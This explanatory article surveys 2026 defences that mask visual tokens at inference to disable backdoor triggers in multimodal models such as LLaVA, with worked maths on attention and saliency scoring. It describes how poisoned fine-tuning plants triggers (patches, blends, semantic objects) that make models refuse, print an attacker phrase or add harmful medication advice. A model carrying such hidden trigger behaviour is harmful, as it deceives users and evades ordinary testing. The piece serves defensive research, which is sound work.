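# Masking input tokens at inference to disable backdoor triggers in multimodal models

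## What is a backdoor in a multimodal model, and what does it mean to mask a token?

A multimodal language model takes an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in the model during training and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. For example, a small black square in a photograph may cause the model to refuse to answer.

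Most existing defences for these models retrain them. Several defences from 2026 instead hide some of the units that represent the image inside the model while it runs, so the trigger loses its effect without any change to the weights. How a language model takes in an image determines what those units are and what hiding one means.

### From pixels to visual tokens

Much of the research on such backdoors uses LLaVA-1.5, an openly released model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts: a vision encoder (CLIP ViT-L, a network trained to match pictures with captions), a language model (Vicuna), and a two-layer network between them, called the projector or adapter, that converts the encoder's output into the language model's input format.

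Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a dog on a lawn and asks, "What animal is this?" The software pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes. The encoder divides the result into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes one vector for each patch. It does this using attention, the set of weights a transformer network uses to draw information from other positions when it updates one position. Every patch can draw on every other, so the vector for a patch of grass may also contain a little information about the dog.

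The projector then turns each of the 576 vectors into a visual token, a vector that represents one part of the image and is as long as the vectors that represent words. In the 7-billion-parameter version, that length is 4,096 numbers, according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026).

The rest of the path appears in the work of Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. The visual tokens and the tokens of the question form one sequence, so a ten-token question makes an input of 586 vectors. At each of the language model's 32 layers, every token's vector receives two additions:

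h(new) = h(old) + a + f

Here a is the information the token receives from other tokens through attention, and f is the output of a feed-forward network at that position. To compute a, the model scores every token at the same or an earlier position, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the information at those positions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. It then chooses an entry, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process, which makes LLaVA an autoregressive model.

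Neo and colleagues removed visual tokens and checked which objects the model could no longer name. They found that information about an object is mostly in the tokens at the object's location in the image. Masking relies on this, because if the encoder spread every detail evenly over all 576 tokens, no small set of them would be worth masking.

Other models use different grids. InternVL3.5 takes 448 × 448-pixel images and merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one, which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. LLaVA-NeXT divides a high-resolution image into several views and encodes each separately. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) uses up to five views in its experiments, which gives at most 2,880 visual tokens.

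### How poisoned fine-tuning plants a backdoor

Organisations often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. Each example has an image, a question and the right answer. An attacker with access to those examples can plant a backdoor by altering only some of them.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues, in *PurMM*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, give a clean case. They put a black square at the centre of an image, with a side 1/16 that of the image, and replaced the right answer with "I can't answer your question!". In symbols, the altered image is

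I′ = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ P

where M is a grid of zeros with ones at the place of the square, P is the trigger pattern, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where M is 0 the photograph stays; where M is 1 the trigger replaces it. They did this to 10% of the images (the poisoning rate) and fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the mixture with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small number of added weights.

The training procedure itself was ordinary. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, defines the objective as the loss on clean examples plus λ times the loss on poisoned examples. For an attacker who changes only the data, λ = 1 and both terms use the same ordinary loss. To make the sum small, the model has to answer correctly on clean images and refuse on images with the square. The square is the only consistent difference between the two groups, so training links refusal to the square.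 On ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions, Jiang and colleagues' model refused on 99.55% of inputs with the square and scored 87.26% on inputs without it.

On a square image at LLaVA's resolution, the square trigger's side is 336 / 16 = 21 pixels. It sits at the centre of the image, where four patches meet, so it touches only four of the 576 visual tokens.

How much poison a backdoor needs depends on the trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, with about 1% of the training data poisoned to make LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse, text triggers worked every time and a faint second image blended over the whole picture worked 97.3% of the time, but a small patch never worked. The experiments on masking use far more poison. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20% of their data by default in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned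 half of theirs, 1,500 of 3,000 examples, in the main experiments of *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. Most patch backdoors in this literature have been strongly reinforced by training.

An attacker can also choose a subtler output than a fixed refusal. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained models to change a single word of an otherwise correct description, such as "red" to "green" for a traffic light, or to append harmful medication advice to a correct medical description. A reader has much less reason to suspect these answers than a fixed refusal.

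### Who could do this, and what the defender can reach

The attacker with the least access controls only the training examples. This attacker publishes a poisoned dataset for others to train on, or uploads one to a service that fine-tunes models for customers.

A dishonest fine-tuning service has much more power, since it runs the whole training and the customer sees only the result. Zhang and colleagues assume this attacker, but allow it to alter only the parts meant for tuning, such as the projector or the LoRA weights. They reason that the vision encoder and the language model are public, so a customer can compare their weights with the official release and notice any change.

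That reasoning doesn't cover the case where the attacker is the developer. Yuan and colleagues consider a malicious developer or provider who trains every parameter, including those of the vision encoder. A newly published model also has no earlier official release to compare it with. A tampered checkpoint on a public hub such as Hugging Face may come from either kind of attacker, or from someone who only poisoned the data before fine-tuning, the case Jiang and colleagues consider.

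The three masking defences of 2026 also put the defender in different positions.

| Defence | Who defends | What the defender can see | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurMM (Jiang and colleagues) | The deployer or API provider | The model's internal computations | How the model runs |
| CleanSight (Zhang and colleagues) | Whoever runs the model | Attention weights, and a small clean set (200 examples by default) | How the model runs |
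| DiSP (Wan and colleagues) | Whoever trains the model | The full training set, with no marks on the poisoned examples | The training itself |

None of these defenders knows the trigger or the attacker's chosen answer. Unlike the other defenses, DiSP (last row) uses masking to rewrite the answers in the poisoned training set and then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten data, so its main results describe a repaired model. A company that downloaded a finished checkpoint without the training data could use the masking step but not the full procedure.

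### The kinds of trigger

Most attacks on these models use one of eight kinds.

- A patch is a small block of plain colour or noise, such as the black square above.
- A logo is a small emblem, like the one of 30 × 30 pixels that Yuan and colleagues put in the lower right corner.
- A blended image is a second picture mixed into the entire first one, for instance a Hello Kitty picture at a ratio of 0.2 in the tests of Zhang and colleagues.
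- Warping, the method of an attack by the name of WaNet, bends the whole picture smoothly and too slightly for people to notice.
- An image-specific invisible pattern, as in the attack ISSBA, carries a hidden string of text that a neural network embeds in the pixels, so that the change differs from one picture to the next.
- A semantic object is a real thing in the scene, such as the red traffic light that makes a driving model output "accelerate" in an example by Jiang and colleagues.
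- A text trigger is a special word or a suffix in the question.
- An image-plus-text trigger combines a visual pattern with a textual one, though in *BackdoorVLM* the text usually overwhelmed the image when attackers trained the two together.

Patches and logos are local triggers, which occupy a small region of the image. Blending, warping and image-specific patterns are global triggers, which cover the whole image. An object in the scene has a location but may fill a large part of the image. A text trigger occupies no visual tokens.

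### Three ways to hide a token

Token masking here takes place after the encoder and projector have processed the image. A defender leaves the image unchanged but selects certain visual tokens and keeps their content from the language model in one of three ways.

Wan and colleagues replace each chosen token with a mask embedding, a vector that the model already uses to mean "content missing here". Jiang and colleagues multiply the chosen tokens by zero, which in LLaVA turns each one into a row of 4,096 zeros, and have the model generate its answer again from the altered input. Zhang and colleagues block attention to the chosen tokens without changing their vectors. They add a large negative number b to every score for attention to a chosen token before the model converts scores into weights. The conversion is exponential, so if b were −20, the chosen token's weight relative to the others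 would shrink by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

These operations differ slightly. A mask embedding or a zero vector replaces the token before the first layer, so the language model never receives the original. The position remains, however, and a zeroed position does not stay zero, because each layer adds information from earlier positions. Blocking attention keeps the trigger's vector but lets later positions draw very little from it. With Zhang and colleagues' default settings, the block starts only after layer 12, the last layer they use to detect a poisoned input, and the token takes part as usual until then. None of these methods removes trigger information that the vision encoder may already have spread into neighbouring tokens.

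### Why a diffusion language model has a mask to spare

Multimodal diffusion language models, such as LLaDA-V and LaViDa, already have a mask embedding because they use it to generate text. They start from an answer in which every position is masked and fill in the positions over several steps, rather than writing from left to right.

The model learns to fill in masked tokens during training. For each example, the procedure described by Wan and colleagues draws a time t between 0 and 1 and masks each token of the correct answer independently with probability 1 − α(t), where α falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. This leaves almost the whole answer visible when t is near 0 and hides all of it at t = 1. The model predicts the masked tokens from the image, the question and the rest of the answer, and only the masked positions count towards the loss. At inference, the answer starts as a row of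 masks, and each step replaces some of them with words. The attack tests on LLaDA-V used 32 masks and 32 steps.

So the model has been trained extensively to work around that vector, but only where it marked gaps in answers. Placing it among the visual tokens is a new use. Even so, Wan and colleagues report that the models still produced coherent, fitting text on clean inputs. During generation, the models fill in only the answer and leave the visual masks in place throughout.

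An autoregressive model has no learned entry for missing content, because it is trained to predict the next token from a sequence without gaps. A zero vector is an improvised substitute, and the model may treat it as unusual content rather than as absence. When Neo and colleagues removed tokens from LLaVA for their analysis, they replaced them with the average visual token over 50,000 images. Visual tokens have much larger norms than text tokens, and they wanted the replacement to stay within the range that the model normally receives.

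### What the scores measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. Clean performance is the model's task score on inputs without a trigger. Recovery performance is the model's task score on triggered inputs after the defence acts; Zhang and colleagues call this poisoned utility. For questions, the task score is accuracy or a similar measure. For captions, it is usually CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles those people wrote for the same image.

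A defence that made the model output nothing for every triggered image would have an ASR of zero and a recovery performance of zero. Milder versions of this happen in practice. Jiang and colleagues tested ZIP, an older defence that degrades the image to destroy the trigger and then uses an image-generating model to restore it. On the captioning set Flickr30k, ZIP cut ASR from 83.00% to 20.30%, but captions of triggered images scored only 42.97, compared with 71.23 for clean images with no defence. Most of that loss has little to do with the trigger, because even clean images scored just 54.54 under ZIP. The attacks that still succeeded can account for nearly all the rest. They affected about a fifth of the triggered images, and a refusal scores almost nothing as a caption, so they would lower the average by about 11 points.

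ASR can mislead in the opposite direction when the attacker's goal is a refusal. Wan and colleagues saw ASR rise slightly again when they masked around 75% of the visual tokens. They suggest that a model missing most of the picture may decline to answer whether or not a trigger is present, and the metric counts that refusal as a successful attack. They report ASR with and without the trigger, as well as clean performance on MMMU, a general test of multimodal ability, but they don't report recovery performance. Their tables therefore show how often the attacker's output disappeared, but not how often the right answer replaced it.

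## Why would hiding a few tokens switch off a backdoor?

Defences that hide tokens assume that, in an image containing a trigger, the trigger's tokens get so much attention that little is left for anything else, so the model's answer follows the trigger. If so, hiding those tokens should return attention to its usual pattern and let the model answer the question.

Zhang and colleagues call the effect attention stealing and say that attention shifts from the question to the image. Jiang and colleagues call it attention hijacking and stress that the rest of the picture, such as its objects and scenery, loses attention. Both can happen together, because extra attention on the trigger must be taken from other tokens. Slightly before either name appeared, *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) described attention in LLaVA moving towards the trigger from layer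 to layer, and called this attention collapse.

### Where attention goes on a triggered image

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads. For each head, Zhang and colleagues took the position that is about to produce the next word and computed a ratio:

S = (total attention to visual tokens) / (total attention to the prompt's tokens)

In the middle layers of a normal model, text tokens get much more attention than visual tokens. On triggered images, this pattern reversed. When the trigger was a patch, the visual tokens with unusually high attention weights were located at the patch. Between layers 10 and 24 of LLaVA, the ratio between text and visual attention separated triggered from clean images almost perfectly.

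Rong, Huang and colleagues report supporting evidence in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (AAAI 2026). They planted a patch backdoor in LLaVA and measured what share of the answer token's attention went to the image. The share was consistently higher for the triggered input than for the clean one. Heatmaps in *BackdoorVLM* show a sharp peak on a patch trigger and a wider spread for a blended image.

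In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, fine-tuning changed only the projector, so the language model's attention weights stayed as released. LLaVA's projector also converts each image vector separately. The shift in attention must therefore come from the vectors themselves. The projector learned to turn the trigger's features into vectors that the unchanged language model weights heavily.

Attention stealing is not uniform across heads. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) separately measured attention to the image, the user's question and the system instructions, the fixed text that tells the model how to behave. Only a very small number of heads, in the deeper layers, changed sharply on triggered inputs. Some shifted attention from the system instructions to the trigger. Others shifted attention away from the image, and *TCAP* suggests that these heads no longer need the image because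 the trigger's signal has already reached other positions.

TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise sensible answer, is harder for the theory to explain. An attention map in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows the backdoored model attending both to the trigger in the upper left corner and to the part of the picture that the question is about, so a backdoor apparently can work without drawing attention away from what the question is about. Zhang and colleagues found TrojVLM harder to defend against than the other attacks they tried, and conjecture that it shifts attention only mildly.

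### Flattening attention and altering pixels

High attention on the trigger could be a side effect of the attack rather than the reason it works. To test this, Zhang and colleagues left the image unchanged and mixed the model's attention over the visual tokens with a uniform distribution. The attack success rate fell quickly as they increased the uniform share, and the backdoor stopped working when every visual token had the same weight.

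Suppose a head puts 0.50 of its attention on the image, including 0.40 on four trigger tokens. Averaging over the 576 image tokens gives each one 0.50 / 576 ≈ 0.0009, so the four trigger tokens together get about 0.0035, less than a hundredth of their original share.

In this example the image's total share of attention is still 0.50, so the question's share in that head has not increased. If Zhang and colleagues' averaging worked this way, the attack failed even though the question did not regain attention, at least directly. That would mean the attack works because the model reads the trigger's tokens, and the question's loss of attention is mostly a by-product. The experiment is only a diagnosis, since it compares ASR and a model that weights every part of a picture equally may well give poor answers.

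Changing the pixels worked much less well. Zhang and colleagues tried a Gaussian blur, and a combination of mirroring, shrinking and random rotation. These are the ASR figures for the patch trigger:

| Dataset | No defence | Blur | Mirror, shrink, rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 82.81% |
| OKVQA (questions) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 85.55% |
| COCO (captions) | 99.22% | 84.77% | 31.25% |
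| Flickr8k (captions) | 99.61% | 96.88% | 70.31% |

Pixel changes barely helped on question answering, but on COCO captions the geometric changes stopped about two thirds of the attacks. The blur was only partial. The defended image mixed 70% blurred picture with 30% original, which left a faint, sharp copy of the patch. Half of the fine-tuning examples had carried that patch, so the model had many examples to learn it from.

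Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trigger doesn't act through low-level visual patterns. That seems too strong, since the vision encoder can recognise a trigger only from pixels. Their results show that a strongly trained backdoor survives distortion of the trigger, but covering the trigger is different from distorting it. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) placed a black square over the region that most influenced an image classifier's decision, and ASR dropped dramatically. That defence assumed a rough knowledge of the trigger's size, and a classifier is a simpler system than LLaVA, but the defence worked entirely on pixels. Token masking is more like covering the trigger than blurring it.

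### When the answer changes

Jiang and colleagues compared attention maps at layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32. Clean and triggered images produced similar maps in the shallow layers, but in the deeper layers attention concentrated on the trigger. They argue from this that a backdoored model still does well on clean images because its early layers extract visual features normally and the backdoor disrupts only the deeper layers when a trigger is present.

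Shallow layers may look normal partly because Jiang and colleagues' method averages attention over all heads, which can hide a few odd ones. Zhang and colleagues kept the heads separate and could tell triggered images from clean ones in most layers, though most reliably in the middle layers.

Zhang and colleagues also traced how the answer develops across layers using the logit lens, a technique that converts the vector at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They compared "Yes", the correct answer, with "You", the first word of the attacker's phrase "You have been hacked lol." On clean inputs, "Yes" gained steadily from layer 11 to layer 32. On triggered inputs, the preference shifted gradually towards "You" between layers 24 and 32. With their defence on, the curve for triggered inputs followed the clean one again, except for a small dip around layers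 28 and 29, which they don't explain.

Attention is therefore abnormal by layers 10 to 12, where the defence checks for this, but the answer flips a dozen layers later. This gap makes a late intervention possible. When Zhang and colleagues start blocking after layer 12, the attack still fails, so by then the last position can't have received enough information from the trigger to determine the answer.

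Models process ordinary objects on a similar schedule. Neo and colleagues blocked the last position in LLaVA from attending to an object's tokens and those next to them. Blocking this attention in layers 1 to 10 did not hurt performance, but blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of normal, and blocking it in all layers reduced it to 67%. The model seems to use local detail, which includes a trigger in a patch, mostly in its middle and late layers.

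The model may recognise the trigger well before the late flip, because the logit lens only shows when a preference becomes readable as a word. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied text-only models with backdoors that switch the output language. It used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to find out which of them change the result, and located the trigger's representation between 7.5% and 25% of the model's depth. In a 32-layer model, that would be roughly layers 2 to 8. The comparison is loose because those models don't process images.

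### Scrambling the question

If the trigger has displaced the question, the wording of the question should hardly matter. Rong and colleagues tested this by replacing every token of the question with a random entry from the vocabulary while keeping the image. They then checked whether the two answers shared a phrase, and how far the model's confidence had changed. For confidence they used entropy, averaged over the words of the answer:

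H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next word. H is near zero when the model is almost certain, and grows as the model spreads its probability over more words.

Randomising 10%, 50% and then 100% of the question progressively raised the entropy of the model's output on clean images. On triggered images, the model tended to produce the attacker's phrase regardless of the question, and its confidence hardly changed. The difference was large enough to build a detector on.

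This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The poisoned examples paired the trigger with the same refusal for every question, so training rewarded the model for ignoring the question. Any mechanism that learned the task would produce that refusal regardless of the question, whether or not attention shifted.

### Removing tokens at random

If the signal is in the trigger's tokens, hiding other tokens should leave the attack intact. Jiang and colleagues included two such controls. One zeroed a random 20% of the visual tokens. The other used SparseVLM, a method that discards visual tokens to speed up a model rather than to secure it.

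On ScienceQA with LLaVA, the attack success rate was 99.55% with no defence, 99.21% with random zeroing and 96.78% with SparseVLM. Zeroing the tokens that Jiang and colleagues' method selects reduced it to 0.84%.

The failure of random zeroing in the control is weak evidence about where the signal is. If each of the roughly four tokens under the black square is zeroed with probability 0.2, all four are zeroed with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so at least part of the trigger was almost always visible.

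This does suggest that the attack doesn't need the whole square. Random zeroing should have removed at least one of the four tokens in 59% of images and at least two in 18%, yet ASR fell by only a third of a percentage point. It lowered ASR more on Flickr30k captions, from 83.00% to 77.80%, where the backdoor was weaker to begin with.

SparseVLM's failure is also unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues describe another method for faster inference, FastV, which drops the visual tokens that receive little attention. If SparseVLM also favours tokens with high attention, it will tend to keep the kind of trigger that Jiang and colleagues describe.

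In a far more severe control, Zhang and colleagues replaced their attention-based selection with random removal of 90% of the visual tokens, which left about 58. ASR was 100.00% for both the patch and the blended image, and 98.83% for the image-specific pattern. The patch result is odd, but the results for the two global triggers are easy to explain, because every surviving token may carry part of the pattern.

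Their patch was 30 pixels wide and sat in the upper left of the image. At LLaVA's resolution of 336 pixels, a patch in the corner would overlap a 3 × 3 block of nine tokens. If they added it to a photograph 640 pixels wide before the software shrank it, the patch would end up about 16 pixels wide and might overlap only four. They don't say which image size the 30 pixels refer to, so the range is four to nine tokens.

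The following figures are calculated from the reported numbers, not measured in an experiment. They assume that each token disappears with probability 0.9, with a fresh draw for every image. If k tokens carry the signal, all of them disappear in 0.9ᵏ of the images, and the attack can't work on those images.

| Tokens that carry the signal | Images that lose all of them | Highest possible ASR |
|---|---|---|
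| 4 (a 2 × 2 block) | 66% | 34% |
| 9 (a 3 × 3 block) | 39% | 61% |
| 16 (a 2 × 2 block and the ring around it) | 19% | 81% |
| 25 (a 3 × 3 block and the ring around it) | 7% | 93% |
| 36 (a 2 × 2 block and two rings around it) | 2% | 98% |
| 44 | 1% | 99% |

If only the patch's own tokens carried the signal, the attack success rate (ASR) could not have exceeded roughly 34% to 61%, but it was 100%. Either about 40 or more tokens each carried enough of the trigger to set off the attack, or the result has another cause.

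### Where else the signal could be

The vision encoder may have spread information about the trigger to other tokens. Neo and colleagues measured how far information about ordinary objects spreads in this way. When they replaced only an object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, LLaVA no longer named 33% of the objects it had correctly named in descriptions. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well, for an average of 33.4 in all, raised the loss to 72%, while replacing 40 random tokens caused a loss of about 2%. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated this kind of test on three models and found that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries.

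This kind of leakage is mostly local. Even if it reached one ring of neighbouring tokens, the patch's ASR would still be 93% or less, so leakage in the encoder explains the result only if traces of the trigger spread further than traces of ordinary objects. This is possible. The projector learns from any cue that predicts the attacker's answer, so it might learn to amplify a faint trace in a distant token that plays no part in naming a dog.

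The trigger's signal could also spread through the early layers of the language model. If the random removal began only after layer 12, as hiding does in Zhang and colleagues' full method, the signal had twelve layers in which to reach other positions. A patch in the upper left comes early in the sequence, so nearly all the other visual tokens and the entire question could draw on it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that hiding a few clean tokens does little harm for the same reason, because the early layers have already absorbed them. Liu and colleagues' explanation of why some attention heads shift away from the image also assumes that the signal has moved.

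Text offers a rough parallel. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports that a backdoored model gave most of its attention to the trigger word "zzzz", while a clean model attended to the marker at the start of the prompt. The paper also compares how similar the vectors within a prompt are to one another, and calls a trigger's effect on that similarity "feature assimilation". If the other words' vectors come to resemble the trigger's, removing the trigger word afterward would not remove all trace of it.

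The third possibility is that a backdoored model that can see only a tenth of a picture may produce the attacker's phrase by default, since half of its fine-tuning examples ended with it. This explanation doesn't depend on where the signal is. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues mirrored, shrank and rotated images, some backdoored models often gave the attacker's phrase on pictures without a trigger. Random removal on clean images would test this, but the reported control doesn't, because the detector stayed on and most clean images skipped the removal. The normal clean score of 63.17 therefore doesn't show how the model behaves with 90% of its visual tokens missing.

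On the same question set, selectively hiding tokens by their attention after layer 12 reduced the patch's ASR to 0%. The question stays visible under this method, so strong copies of the signal in its tokens would have survived. If the signal had spread, most of the copies that matter were therefore probably in visual tokens that the method also hides.

That set may be large. By default, Zhang and colleagues hide every visual token to which any head gives a weight above 0.0001. A head that spreads 6% of its attention evenly over 576 tokens gives each of them more than that. In a separate test, a threshold ten times higher also brought ASR close to zero, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens they hid at either threshold. Their method may remove much of the trigger's surroundings along with the trigger.

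Jiang and colleagues' result is easier to interpret in one respect, since their language model never receives the selected tokens and so can't spread their information to other tokens. The attack still succeeded in only 0.84% of cases on ScienceQA, so any trace of the trigger that the encoder had left in the remaining tokens was usually too weak to set it off. But their method can also select neighbours of the tokens with the highest attention, so it is again hard to attribute the effect to the trigger's own four tokens alone.

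In these tests, masking tokens chosen by their attention therefore stops backdoor attacks that survive the random loss of 90% of the image. This doesn't show that the backdoor signal is only in the tokens under the trigger, and the arithmetic for Zhang and colleagues' patch gives some reason to doubt it.

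## How does a defender decide which tokens to hide?

Defenders had to locate unknown triggers before there were multimodal language models. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for image classifiers, which return a single label such as "dog". Its method, BDMAE, hides parts of the picture itself. The three 2026 defences hide tokens inside the model and use different signals to choose them.

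### Masking pixels and restoring them

BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. The network divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches and can redraw a recognisable scene from a quarter of them. A trigger is unrelated to the scene, so the redrawn version is unlikely to contain it.

The defender here can't look inside the classifier and gets only a label for each image. BDMAE covers a random 75% of the patches, redraws them and sends the result to the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues later used BDMAE as a baseline, they did this 25 times per image. Each patch gets two scores:

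- The image score is high where the redrawn picture looks different from the original. BDMAE combines several restorations, keeps only redrawn pixels, and compares the result with the original using SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look.
- The label score is the share of masks that covered the patch and also changed the classifier's label.

These scores need more work. If a trigger fits inside one patch and the label changes whenever a mask covers it, the trigger's patch scores about 0.75. Any other patch scores about 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 on average, because random masks often cover both. With only 25 masks, a few of the other 195 patches will score much closer to 0.75 by chance, and a badly redrawn picture can change the label by itself.

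BDMAE refines the scores over ten rounds. Each round masks half of the highest-scoring patches, favouring adjacent ones because triggers are usually continuous. If the restored image gets a new label, BDMAE raises the scores of the masked patches by a fixed amount and lowers those of the other candidates by the same amount. If the label stays the same, it does the opposite.

The last step averages the two scores and redraws the patches that score above a threshold. BDMAE uses five thresholds, from 0.6 down to 0.4, and blends the five restorations into one image. If the lowest threshold would select more than 25% of the image, or 49 patches, BDMAE raises all five. Sun and colleagues argue for this cap because a trigger shouldn't dominate the picture, and they designed the method for local triggers only.

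The label score is hard to apply to a model that writes free text, since two correct captions of the same photograph can differ in most of their words. Zhang and colleagues kept only the image score when they adapted BDMAE to LLaVA. According to Sun and colleagues, the label score works better than the image score for small triggers, such as a small patch. With the adapted defense, the patch backdoor still succeeded on 88.28% of VQAv2 questions, although its success rate fell to 26.95% on COCO captions. Nobody has tested how much the missing label score contributed to these results.

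### Scoring tokens by their effect on the answer

DiSP, Wan and colleagues' method for diffusion language models, comes closest to the idea behind the label score. It estimates how much the model's answer would change if a given visual token were removed. Removing the tokens one at a time would take hundreds of runs per image, so DiSP uses derivatives to estimate each token's effect, all at once.

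The defense starts with the image, the question and an answer made up entirely of masks. The model runs once and produces logits, the raw scores for every word in the vocabulary, at each position of the answer, which are then converted into a probability distribution p for that position. Wan and colleagues reason that if a trigger controls the answer, the model will assign high probability to the attacker's words from this first step, and the trigger's tokens will influence the prediction most.

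To measure a change in the prediction, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old distribution p and the new one q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

This is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Because zero is its minimum, the slope there is also zero, and the first sign of a small change comes from the curvature. If the logits change by a small amount δ, then

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ, where F = diag(p) − p pᵀ

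F is the Fisher information matrix, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The quantity δᵀ F δ is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes across words. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is right because the probabilities stay the same.

The remaining step is to estimate δ for each visual token. Let Δe_i be the difference between token i and the mask embedding that would replace it, and let J_i be the table of derivatives that gives the change in each logit for a small change in that token. The logits then change by about J_i Δe_i, and the token's saliency is

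s_i = ½ Δe_iᵀ J_iᵀ F J_i Δe_i

For an answer with several positions, the contributions add up.

For one position and a two-word vocabulary with p = (0.9, 0.1), the formula reduces to ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 times the square of the change in the gap between the two logits. A token that shifts the gap by 4 scores ½ × 0.09 × 16 = 0.72, and one that shifts it by 0.5 scores ½ × 0.09 × 0.25, or about 0.011. The first token has eight times the effect on the gap but 64 times the score, because the change is squared, so a few influential tokens can stand out sharply.

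If the model is more confident, with p = (0.99, 0.01), the same shift of 4 scores only 0.079. This fits poorly with Wan and colleagues' reasoning, because they expect the model to be highly confident in the attacker's words, and the formula gives confident positions little weight. Suppose a trigger token shifts the gap by 4 at a position where p = (0.99, 0.01), while a token on a dog shifts the gap by 1 at a position where p = (0.5, 0.5). The dog token scores ½ × 0.25 × 1 = 0.125 and ranks above the trigger token.

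The approximation also assumes a small change, but replacing a whole token may be a large one. The next table compares the score with the exact KL divergence for the two-word vocabulary. The score depends on the square of the shift, so it is the same whether the gap shrinks or grows.

| Probability of the likelier word | Shift in the gap | Saliency score | Exact KL if the gap shrinks | Exact KL if it grows |
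|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.72 | 1.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.079 | 0.39 | 0.030 |

Removing a trigger should reduce the lead of the attacker's answer over the correct one. In the last row, the exact effect of this reduction is about five times the score. DiSP's score therefore underestimates the change it is meant to detect, especially where the model is most confident.

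These calculations show a weakness in the formula, but they don't show that DiSP usually misses the trigger. A trigger may shift the logits by much more than 4, and the score grows with the square of that shift. The trigger may also affect every word of the attacker's phrase, and those effects add up in the score. DiSP only needs the trigger's tokens to fall within the top 30% or 50%, which leaves a wide margin for error.

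There is also some indirect evidence that the ranking is useful. When Wan and colleagues chose tokens at random instead, ASR stayed at 88% or higher, compared with less than 1% for the full method. The evidence is indirect because they measured ASR in models they had fine-tuned on the resulting answers.

### Estimating the scores with random probes

Calculating J directly would take a lot of computation, because it has a row for every vocabulary entry at every answer position. Wan and colleagues avoid this with a Hutchinson estimator, which replaces a large matrix calculation with an average over random vectors.

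They draw a random vector q whose covariance is F, multiply it by the logits and add up the products to get a single number. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes derivatives during training, then gives the gradient g_i of that number for every visual token in one backward pass. The estimate over m random draws is

ŝ_i = (1 / 2m) Σ ⟨g_i, Δe_i⟩²

where ⟨g_i, Δe_i⟩ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' entries.

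In the two-word example with p = (0.9, 0.1), each draw has the form q = 0.3z × (1, −1), where z is a standard normal random number. The token that shifts the gap by 4 gives 0.3z × 4 = 1.2z. Its square averages 1.44, and half of that is 0.72, the same as before. The scores from a single draw may be far off, but in this example the draw scales every token's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With many words and positions, different draws can rank the tokens differently, so a reliable ranking requires averaging enough draws. To reduce computation further, Wan and colleagues keep only the highest logits at each position.

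DiSP then replaces the highest-scoring tokens with the mask embedding. The share it replaces is fixed at 30% for LLaDA-V and 50% for LaViDa.

DiSP masks the same fixed share of tokens in every image, with or without a trigger, and the score it uses measures influence of any kind. On a clean photograph of a dog with the question "What animal is this?", the dog's tokens probably influence the answer most, so DiSP is likely to mask many of them. If the model still answers correctly, it must be using information in the unmasked tokens.

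Little in the formula depends on a diffusion model, though the all-mask answer lets a single run cover every position. In an autoregressive model such as LLaVA, the same calculation could score tokens by their effect on the first word, but Wan and colleagues don't test this.

### Clustering tokens by attention

PurMM, by Jiang and colleagues, looks for visual tokens that receive unusually high attention. It records attention in every layer while the model generates an answer as usual, so it needs no derivatives.

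In each layer, PurMM first averages the attention weights over all heads. For visual token j, it then takes the average attention from every position that can draw on it:

v_j = (1 / (T − j + 1)) Σ A[i, j], for i from j to T

Here T is the length of the sequence and A[i, j] is the attention that position i gives to position j. The average covers only positions from j onwards, because a position in LLaVA's language model can't attend to later ones. It includes attention from other visual tokens, the question, and the position about to produce the answer.

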